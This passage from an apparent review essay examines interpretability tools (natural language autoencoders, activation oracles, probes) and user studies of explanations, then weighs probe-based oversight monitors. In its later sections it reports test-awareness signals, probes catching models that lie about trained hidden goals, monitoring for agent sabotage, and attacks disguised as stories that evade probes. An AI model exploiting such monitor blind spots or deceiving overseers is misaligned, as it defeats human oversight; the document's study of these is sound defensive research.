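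The reconstructor may need only the first half of this description, which identifies the state. If so, deleting the second half would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second half with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention would distinguish the three versions, because only the original predicts that changing the state will make the model blunter or gentler.

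A state's purpose might leave traces in the activations. A model that is softening its own bad news may be in a different state from one that is quoting somebody else's apology, and a true statement of purpose would then help the reconstructor tell them apart. Šekrst and Geld accept that such wording can affect the score, but they argue that it raises the score by moving the reconstruction closer to h, and that a false statement that moved it equally close would score the same. They interpret the deletion experiment the same way. Deleting false claims on a related subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, whereas a reconstructor that checked for truth would treat all false claims alike.

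An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï summarises, supports them. Zhang and Turner trained two NLAs on the same model and changed only the warm start, so that one began by making implausible claims. After training, that NLA had an FVE of 0.68 and the ordinary one had 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the ordinary one's. Two sets of descriptions can therefore have almost the same FVE when one has about ten times the other's share of plausible claims. Training also reduced the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims, from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%.

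Anthropic doesn't treat reconstruction as proof either. It advises people to read the descriptions for themes instead of relying on single claims, and to confirm what they find by other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in their case studies. In one, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, but the model still reported 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph then showed the same thing. When an NLA's descriptions are used as hypotheses in this way, it doesn't matter much that its training doesn't test whether they are true.

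Šekrst and Geld answer that this advice fails in the cases the tool is meant to catch, such as a hidden belief or a deceptive plan. Engineers can't confirm a hypothesis about either, because nobody has an independent record of what a production model believes. They can confirm one about a wrong sum or a switch into Russian, but people need the advice least in those cases.

The main example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reports signs of it in the descriptions for 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark, and for 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, where Claude never voiced any suspicion. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1%. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them suggested awareness. This rule can turn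 a small error rate into a large one. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would flag about 22% of transcripts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that false alarms are rare there, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested what changes the measure. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test questions to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state must track the difference between tests and real use. But a state that represented artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same way, and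 these experiments do not show that the state is a belief about being tested.

The weaker conclusion is enough for some purposes. If a model has any internal state that reliably distinguishes tests from real use, its overseers have reason to doubt that its good behaviour in tests will continue outside them, whatever that state should be called. They would need the stronger claim to conclude that the model behaved well because it knew they were watching.

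Šekrst and Geld propose a way to check claims about what a state does that takes less work. An auditor edits the claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim, and she should mark it as unverified. If the result does change, she steers the model with the difference between the two results and sees whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. The reward experiment used the same procedure, so the doubt they raised there also applies here: steering may act like an extra sentence in the prompt. A claim that fails the check deserves less trust, but one that passes could still be wrong about what kind of state it describes.

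### Tests since the release

Denamganaï tested an openly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. This favours the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the test compares its output with the real activations, which a human reader would not see. In the first test, each conversation's own description came closer to its activations than descriptions of eight other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The second test compared each description with copies in which only one claim had been made false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original came closer only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and with just 35 conversations the margin of error includes 50%.

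Making one claim false increased the reconstruction error (the angle between the guessed and real activations) by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to a change in wording than to a false claim, as we would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

The test has an important weakness because Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original descriptions were true, and such descriptions often contain invented details. If the original claim was already false, it had no expected advantage over the altered one in reconstruction, which would pull the result towards 50%. The altered claims also concerned only the content of the conversation, so the test doesn't show how well an NLA describes a model's plans or beliefs.

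*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a wider set of tests on another small model, Qwen3-8B. The tests were not independent, because Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the method, and Bazzani did the work in an Anthropic programme. Some of the results favour NLAs. Qwen3-8B was asked to guess a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the descriptions revealed information that the model had but did not use when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may not need the activations for this.

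Other results also show that the reconstruction score is a poor measure of usefulness. Over 500 rounds of training, scores on every test improved at first, but after about round 100 the descriptions became less informative about historical period and about the methods the model used to solve maths problems, while the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions. Much of a good score can therefore come from repeating what the model has just read.

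The researchers also tried to reduce false claims directly. In a short final phase of training, another model rewarded claims it could confirm from the text and penalised those it could refute. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When the researchers used the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. But they instructed the judging model to ignore claims it couldn't check, including claims about the described model's inner state. The method therefore directly targets only claims that readers can already check for themselves.

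The test closest to output faithfulness checks whether a description helps predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, builds such tests from real behaviour. In one example, a model misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min", and the claim to judge was that renaming them "a" and "b" would change how often it made this mistake. The researchers ran the edited prompts and counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible too, because they came from hypotheses that an investigator had thought worth testing.

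According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLAs and several other techniques that use activations were no better at this than a method that saw only the transcript. In their own experiment, an NLA had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and its performance stopped improving early in training, whatever changes they made to the method. They suggest a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. If so, an account could be perfectly faithful to the activations at one point and still give a loan applicant no idea what to change.

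### Asking the activations a question

An activation oracle also turns activations into English, but it answers a researcher's questions about them, such as whether they represent the prompt as a test. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers, for instance because they wrote an instruction into the original prompt. An NLA's main training doesn't provide correct answers. Because an activation oracle learns from known answers, it may be less reliable on subjects for which nobody has them, such as hidden beliefs.

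The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents its user as Russian, an oracle may answer yes because that sounds likely. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted provides better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes of wording moved the scores of oracles they had trained by up to 10 points either way. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about a code that users had chosen because it was easy to remember.

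Oracles have also succeeded in experiments that Denamganaï describes, where they recovered secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its conversations. A method that reads only the transcript has no direct record of such secrets. But Denamganaï reports that in AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, tools that only converse with a model outperformed tools that read its internals, including oracles.

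### Useful without being understood

Such comparisons are central to a wider dispute about what interpretability research is for. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers proposed a more pragmatic programme, in which the field would move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would measure progress on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. Researchers would keep using probes and steering vectors, but a method would have to improve results on such a task. This approach is attractive because fully understanding large networks may take many years, and nobody can say in advance which parts of that understanding will help.

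Critics objected in 2026 that usefulness and understanding differ, and that measuring usefulness will draw effort away from understanding. Research on internals takes a lot of computation. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, after the warm start, and using one to describe every word of a long conversation is impractical. If such methods are judged by the same scores as methods that need less computation and never examine the model's internals, researchers will keep whichever methods raise a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The critics think NLAs may fail by both standards. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence, so an NLA provides little understanding, and a sentence describing reasoning that never took place could mislead people who rely on it for safety.

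The second half of that criticism goes too far, since NLAs helped auditors find a planted motive and led engineers to faulty training data. The first half is stronger, because Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional heat-map, which improved users' decisions while misrepresenting the model, would do well on a purely practical measure. An NLA whose verbalizer reproduced the Oxford study from memory instead of reading it from the activations would do equally well in the auditing game.

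The practical standard works when researchers can eventually check whether the tool was right, as they could from the training data in the Russian case. It is harder to apply to hidden beliefs, because researchers have to practise on models in which they planted the secret themselves. Success on those models is encouraging only if a motive that arose by accident would leave similar traces in the activations, and finding that out requires some understanding of how models represent their motives. A pragmatic researcher therefore needs to answer some questions about mechanism to choose her tasks well.

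## What explanations do to people's judgment

To find out whether an explanation is useful, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they do. Many have done so, but they often measure different things. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a panel that explains a model's predictions. Researchers could measure whether the officers like the panel, whether it makes them trust the model more, or whether they rely on the model correctly, accepting its right predictions and rejecting its wrong ones. They could also measure whether the officers make better decisions by the bank's own standard, such as how much of the money it lends is repaid.

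An explanation can increase people's trust in a model without improving how they rely on it or the decisions they make. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A loan officer who trusts the model more will accept more of its predictions, both right and wrong, unless something helps her tell them apart. Even if she relies on it correctly more often, her decisions may hardly improve if the errors she catches concern small loans. The TalkTuner study mostly measured what its 19 participants liked and trusted.

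Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Watching a chatbot drift

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested whether a display of activations helps people judge a chatbot whose behaviour changes as they talk to it. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each trait, they took the average activations from replies that expressed it and subtracted the average from replies that expressed its opposite, which gave a direction v. After each user message, the chatbot's score for the trait was

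s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²,

where a is the list of activations at the end of the message, just before the model replies. The display showed the scores as wedges around a circle. A second chart traced one trait from turn to turn, and an alert named the trait that had just changed most.

All 246 participants first chatted for ten minutes without a display. In a second chat, 81 of them had no display, 85 had a static one based only on the chatbot's system prompt (its standing instructions), and 80 had one that updated after every message. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on the six traits, and the researchers measured each person's error as the distance between their ratings and the average activation scores for that conversation. People with either display made smaller errors than people without one (d = 0.36), and errors were smaller with the updating display than with the static one (d = 0.32).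 Only the group without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, and they did not become more accurate.

The main problem is that the researchers graded people's ratings against the same scores the display showed, so someone who copied the display would have done well even if it misdescribed the chatbot. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they couldn't read the answer off the screen at any one moment. That makes copying harder, although the updating display kept a record of every turn. It doesn't show that the scores described the chatbot accurately.

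One participant asked for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. The replies seemed supportive, so the participant ignored the display and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The displayed empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the study counted the rating as a large error. But if empathy means how the chatbot treats people, the participant may have been right and the display wrong. In another conversation, the empathy score fell from slightly positive to −0.65 when the participant asked about retirement savings. The drop may only mean that the new subject called for less sympathy, although that participant also found the chatbot robotic and uncaring.

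Before the experiment, the researchers checked the scores against system prompts that asked for each trait at ten different levels. The scores rose steadily with the level requested (R² was at least 0.90 for every trait, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). This shows that the scores track a model's instructions, a weaker result than showing that they track its replies in free conversation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can read a display of activations, but it does not show whether reading one helps them know how a chatbot is behaving. Independent raters who saw only the transcripts could have provided a separate standard for checking participants' answers.

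### Designing a chatbot

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, tested such a display. Eighty people wrote system prompts for a chatbot meant to give emotional support, then talked to it for up to ten minutes. Before the chat, 42 of them saw a circular display of traits predicted from the activations their prompt produced. They rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to use it again. They also trusted their chatbots more than the other participants did, averaging 5.60 compared with 5.13 (d = 0.46).

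But the display didn't noticeably change what people made. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 prompts each, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the two groups' finished chatbots had similar trait scores. The display also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

Even the effect on trust is uncertain. It was the only significant result among ten comparisons of the two groups' answers, with a p-value of 0.042. If the display affected none of the answers and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach significance about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much their trust changed during the study.

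The study is more informative about whether people need help judging their chatbots. People misjudged 11 of 15 traits. For example, they expected their chatbots to be more honest and less sycophantic than the activation scores indicated. But they made these predictions before seeing the display, so the errors don't show whether the display would have corrected them. The scores were also a poor standard for some traits, such as hallucination, where R² was only 0.34.

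In the later study, trust rose slightly among people without a display, but people with one reported no increase. A circle that shows a kind, respectful chatbot may reassure the person who designed it, while one that keeps changing shape may worry its user. Either reaction could be appropriate, so a rise in trust alone doesn't show that a display works.

### Thinking written for show

A display can also raise trust when it has no connection to the model's computation. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. A chatbot built on GPT-4o gave each a short suggestion. For 157 of them, a panel first displayed the chatbot's "thinking" text for five seconds. The researchers had generated this text with a separate prompt that asked for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions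 in either an emotionally supportive or an expert tone. The same prompt produced the suggestions for everyone.

On a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, the chatbot averaged 71.6 with expert thinking and 61.7 without any thinking, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Supportive thinking raised ratings of its warmth from 4.01 to 4.71 out of 7. Neither kind of thinking significantly changed how competent people thought the chatbot was or how much they wanted to use it again. Some participants found the supportive version patronising or fake.

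Several people thought the text described how the chatbot had reached its suggestion. One wrote that the text confirmed that the information was "based on what it considered reliable sources", although the chatbot had only been prompted to sound that way. The five-second pause may also have contributed. People who saw no thinking had no pause, and one participant said the pause made the conversation feel more human.

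Trust rose about as much as it did in *Neural Transparency*, where the display did come from activations. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and questions, but it shows why a developer can't cite users' trust as evidence that a display is faithful. Cox and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice or benefited from it.

### Fraud analysts at work

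Fraud analysts have more at stake, and researchers can check their decisions against what happened. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with a large online retailer whose model scores each transaction for risk. The retailer sends uncertain cases to analysts, who can approve a transaction, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

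Three professional analysts reviewed real past transactions in seven versions of the software, 500 in each. One version showed only the transaction's details, and another added the model's score. Three more added an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a form of SHAP for models made of decision trees) or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six features that mattered most to the score, in red if they suggested fraud and green if they didn't. The last two versions listed features that were either random or plainly irrelevant, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

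The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. They counted declining an honest $100 purchase as an $80 loss, because the customer may pay another way but may also never come back. They counted approving a fraudulent $100 purchase as a $300 loss.

The model's score made the analysts about 28 seconds faster per transaction and raised their accuracy from 77% to 82%, but didn't significantly reduce the money lost. Explanations brought no further improvement. Losses were 8.9% with the score alone and, not significantly different, between 9.7% and 11.6% with the three explanation methods. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Yet the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure of was over 10 percentage points higher with explanations.

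Jesus and colleagues had tested the same methods on the same three analysts in 2021 and found that explanations improved accuracy. Half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the later one. The analysts couldn't escalate a case, and every error counted equally, whatever the transaction was worth. The choice of comparison can matter as much as the measure. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted low blood oxygen better with a model and its explanations than with neither. Nobody tested the model without the explanations, so the model alone may account for the improvement.

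The fraud study can't rule out a modest benefit. A few expensive mistakes could have hidden it, because at a fraud rate of 15%, each version contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions. The analysts also saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations, while still getting used to them.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a worse outcome in an experiment modelled on matching papers to peer reviewers. Participants had to find the article that fitted a summary. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought the highlights helpful, but as a group they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP did not highlight the phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the right article from the others. A tool that highlighted passages similar to the summary, without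 explaining the model, led to better decisions than either the standard explanations or the scores alone. Fok and Weld's verifiability argument would predict this, because such highlights help people check the match themselves.

The first two rows of the table show people's confidence in their own decisions or their opinion of the help they received, and the last two show their trust in a chatbot.

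| Study | Comparison | Trust or confidence | Accuracy or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Explanations or score alone | Sure over 10 points more often | No significant change |
| Chen and Talwalkar | Explanations or score alone | More confident | Significantly worse |
| Karny and colleagues, 2025 | Activation display or none | 5.60 or 5.13 out of 7 | No significant change in the chatbots |
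| Cox and colleagues | Expert "thinking" or none | 71.6 or 61.7 out of 100 | Not measured |

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people often found a language model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. To measure whether people rely on a model correctly, an experiment has to include both right and wrong answers and count how often people accept each. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly.

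The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer written afterwards, and arguments for and against the answer. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
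|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, and people who saw it judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. The two-sided version looks better where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group made only about 200 judgments, so the 6.6-point gap between the best groups and the group with no explanation is about 13 judgments and could be due to chance.

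The two-sided arguments were not presented as an account of how DeepSeek R1 had worked, while the chain of thought was at least part of its working. Participants' judgments were equally accurate with either, which suggests that people can learn something about an answer from both. Participants also rated the chain of thought and its summary least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer.

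Counterfactual explanations, which the output view recommends for loan decisions, have had mixed results. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by how often people relied on the AI. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value didn't increase it significantly. When the researchers hid important features of the case, the ranges made no difference either. More reliance is an improvement only if the increase comes mainly in cases where the AI is right.

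### Varying faithfulness alone

Most of these experiments compare an explanation with no explanation, so they can't show whether any benefit comes from faithfulness. To test that, researchers would have to vary faithfulness and keep the presentation the same. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, came close to doing this. Participants judged whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's label. Some saw the four words that mattered most to the classifier highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted in the same way, and some saw no highlights. The experiment used three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, and 286 people gave usable answers.

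The researchers confirmed the difference in fidelity by giving the classifiers only the highlighted words. The classifiers repeated their original verdict at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights, compared with 72% to 77% with random words. Random highlights lowered people's trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, but faithful ones didn't. Both kinds lowered trust in the most accurate classifier. Faithful highlights didn't persuade people to trust the worst classifier. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did.

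In this design, the explanations share a format but differ in plausibility, because random words often make no sense as reasons. People may have reacted to the nonsense rather than to the lack of faithfulness. The keep test also establishes only output faithfulness. The study measured trust rather than the quality of decisions, partly by counting how often people gave up a correct judgment to agree with the classifier.

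The random features in the fraud study have the same weakness, but that study did measure decisions. The analysts thought much less of the information when the features were random, yet losses were 9.0%, no worse than with the real explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), researchers told a language model to lie about its reasoning. People who ranked its responses side by side trusted those explanations less. But according to Palod and colleagues, people who saw them in isolation trusted them as much as the others. An instruction to lie also changes the wording, so this experiment doesn't isolate faithfulness either.

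A better experiment would keep the explanation the same and change the model behind it. Suppose all participants read "income exceeded debt by enough", but half work with the income model from the loan example and half with the postcode model. Both groups see identical screens for past applicants, so any difference in their trust or decisions must be due to chance. The income-model group should better predict their model's decisions for new applicants, but that would show the value of output faithfulness.

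To isolate internal faithfulness, the researchers could replace the postcode model with the lookup table. Both groups would then see the same thing for every applicant, so their results could differ only if their task was to change the model itself.

With chatbots, by contrast, nobody knows in advance whether the internals contain information about future replies that the text doesn't. To find out, researchers could show three groups the same circular display of traits, with scores from a different source for each group. The first group's scores would come from the chatbot's activations, the second's from a language model that rates the text of the replies, and the third's from the activations in somebody else's conversation. Participants would then predict how the chatbot would respond to further messages, and independent raters would score its actual responses.

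If the real activations helped no more than a stranger's, any benefit would come from having a display at all. If they helped more than ratings of the text, that would be direct evidence for looking inside the model. Karny and colleagues chose activations because they expect such an advantage. They suggest that a chatbot might be disposed to flatter its user before any flattery appears in its replies. But their experiment included neither a display of a stranger's activations nor one of text ratings.

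Participants should also have a real decision to make, such as whether to act on the chatbot's advice. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite evidence that people's ability to predict a model's output is a poor guide to their performance on a real task. Researchers would need about 120 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.36, the size Karny and colleagues found when comparing a display with no display. The difference between two displays is probably smaller, and for d = 0.2 they would need nearly 400 people per group.

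## How the two standards trade off in oversight dashboards

An overseer responsible for a popular chatbot can't read every conversation, so she needs an alarm to pick out the ones worth opening. The alarm only has to go off more often when there is trouble. If harmful conversations mostly took place late at night, the time of day could serve as a crude alarm, even if it had no effect on the chatbot's replies. When she opens a conversation and finds a harmful reply, she also needs a diagnosis, which is a claim about what caused the reply, so that she can fix the problem.

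Much of the criticism of probes applies to diagnoses but not to alarms. A probe may read a property that the model never uses. A complicated probe may even compute the property from other signals, in which case, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it shows only that the property can be computed from the activations. Either mistake could send an engineer to the wrong part of the model. An overseer who only wants to know which conversation to open is unaffected by them, as long as the flagged conversations keep turning out to be harmful. So a probe used as an alarm doesn't need to be faithful to the model's internal computation, even though it reads the model's internals. Its readings do need to stay correlated with harm, and an accidental correlation may disappear when the users or the model change.

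*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The probes could detect hallucinations, but steering the activations did not correct them in any of the seven models. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations about as well as the probes or better. The probes' remaining advantage was that they could give a warning before the model wrote anything.

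To support a diagnosis, someone has to change the suspected cause and see whether the fault changes too. They edit the input if they suspect the cause is there, or run an intervention test if they suspect an internal state.

### One harmful conversation in ten thousand

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. An alarm flags 90% of them and 1% of the rest, which comes to 90 harmful conversations and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations, or 0.9%, are harmful. The alarm is still informative, because a flagged conversation is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as a random one. But the overseer would have to open about 111 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

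She could run a second check with the same error rates on the flagged conversations. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 81 of the 90 harmful conversations and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so 45% of the conversations still flagged are harmful. If it makes exactly the same errors as the first check, it flags every conversation again and doesn't help her.

| Checks | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Flags that are right |
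|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two checks, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two checks, partly shared false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Two checks, identical errors | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the third row, the second check wrongly confirms 10% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, and even that much overlap removes most of the benefit.

Requiring both checks to agree also means missing nine more harmful conversations. If misses are worse than wasted time, she can open every conversation that either check flags. If the checks' errors are independent, this catches 99 harmful conversations but also brings in 19,898 harmless ones. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the general rule that requiring both checks helps when their false alarms fall on different cases, and accepting either helps when their misses do. Its experiment combined a monitor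 of internal features with a handwritten rule about sentence structure. Requiring both removed every false alarm, but this was guaranteed because the handwritten rule never gave one, so the result doesn't show how often realistic monitors err independently.

The practical reason to pair an output-level signal with an internal one is that they should share fewer errors than two output-level signals would. Two classifiers that read the text may both misjudge a novelist's murder scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information from a model. The scores of a probe and a text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers, and averaging the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than averaging two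 text classifiers.

That is good evidence that the probe and the text classifier miss different attacks. But the gain from 0.9% to 45% depends on false alarms, which happen in harmless conversations, and the 7,000 exchanges provide little evidence about those. Cunningham and colleagues did find that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared monitors that used the visible text, the activations or both, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms under 5%. Adding activations to the text raised the detection rate for high-stakes messages from 38% to 64%, although the text monitor in that test looked only at wording. For predicting refusals, the rate rose from 61% to 72%, but activations alone did equally well, so this result supports using activations but not combining them with text. In a third test, on whether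 an agent would obey instructions planted in material it had read, adding activations didn't help.

Gao also argues that there is a theoretical limit to what any probe can add, because the text a given model has processed completely determines its activations. If a probe outperforms a text monitor, the monitor has missed something in the text that a better monitor might extract.

This assumes that the overseer knows what is in her model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Researchers had trained the goal into only one of them, so only that model was lying. Nobody could tell from the transcript which model was lying, because the difference lay in the models' weights. A probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An overseer who doesn't know what training has put into her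 model therefore has a reason to look inside it, however carefully she reads its text. She would still need a second check, because at those rates, 1,000,000 denials containing 100 lies would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

### What each check costs

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to process the same token, or two per parameter. That is about 21,000 times as many as the probe needs, mainly because the probe uses activations that Gemma has already computed to reply.

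The same rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of the computation a Natural Language Autoencoder needs. The half that writes descriptions is as large as the model it describes, so for Gemma 3 27B, each token it writes would take about 54 billion operations. The table assumes a 2,000-token conversation with a 100-token description at each of 50 points, the number of points that Anthropic's researchers sampled when they looked for evaluation awareness.

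| Check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Probe on every token | 0.75 billion operations |
| Small language model reading the text | 16 trillion operations |
| Written descriptions at 50 points | 270 trillion operations |
| Tracing a circuit by hand | A few hours of a researcher's time for a short prompt |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* and applies to prompts of only tens of words. At three hours each, tracing all 10,089 conversations that the single alarm flagged would take about 30,000 hours. Tracing only the 181 that survived two independent checks would take 543 hours, or about three months of work for one person.

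The resources each method requires largely determine the order in which the methods are used. A probe can run on everything, and a language model can read what the probe flags. A person can then read what remains after the language model's review, and researchers can trace the computation in the few cases where the harm is real and its cause matters. The first and last steps both use the monitored model's internals, but only the last has to be faithful to its computation.

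### Probes on live traffic

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommended using probes as the first stage of such a sequence. Its probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text. The paper left open whether probing activations has any advantage besides using less compute, a question that the experiment with the two denials partly answers.

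Cunningham and colleagues built a system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a text classifier. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated 5.5% of the traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a text classifier on every exchange. At these rates, 1,000,000 conversations would produce about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags. If 100 of those conversations were harmful, at most 20% of the flags could be right, so a very low flag rate doesn't show that most flags are correct.

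Google has put probes into its public Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests that informed this deployment. The selected probe caught 91% of short attack requests and gave false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, rates close to those of the invented alarm above. If 100 in 1,000,000 requests were attacks, about 1.3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks. The false alarm rate rose to 6.7% on harmless security questions that resembled attacks.

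The tests also showed that a probe can fail when conditions change. A simple probe that averaged its readings over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, where a few harmful sentences made little difference to the average. The selected probe, designed to detect short suspicious stretches, missed only 3%. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classified prompts from their text. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by sending Flash only the prompts for which the probe's score was inconclusive, about 8%. This combination seemed to make fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped.

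OpenAI described a similar arrangement for its internal agents in October 2026. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the arrangement has four layers: probes, a model that reads the conversation and the chain of thought, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, and, for sensitive work, a comparison with network logs.

Research on probes often reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On a benchmark of sabotage by AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that couldn't see the agents' reasoning. But an overseer has to choose a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how well a monitor performs at that threshold. One of Gao's monitors for planted instructions had an AUROC of 92%,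 yet it caught none of 38 harmful cases when Gao set the threshold for 5% false alarms. Two related monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms had false alarm rates of 19% and 20% on new cases.

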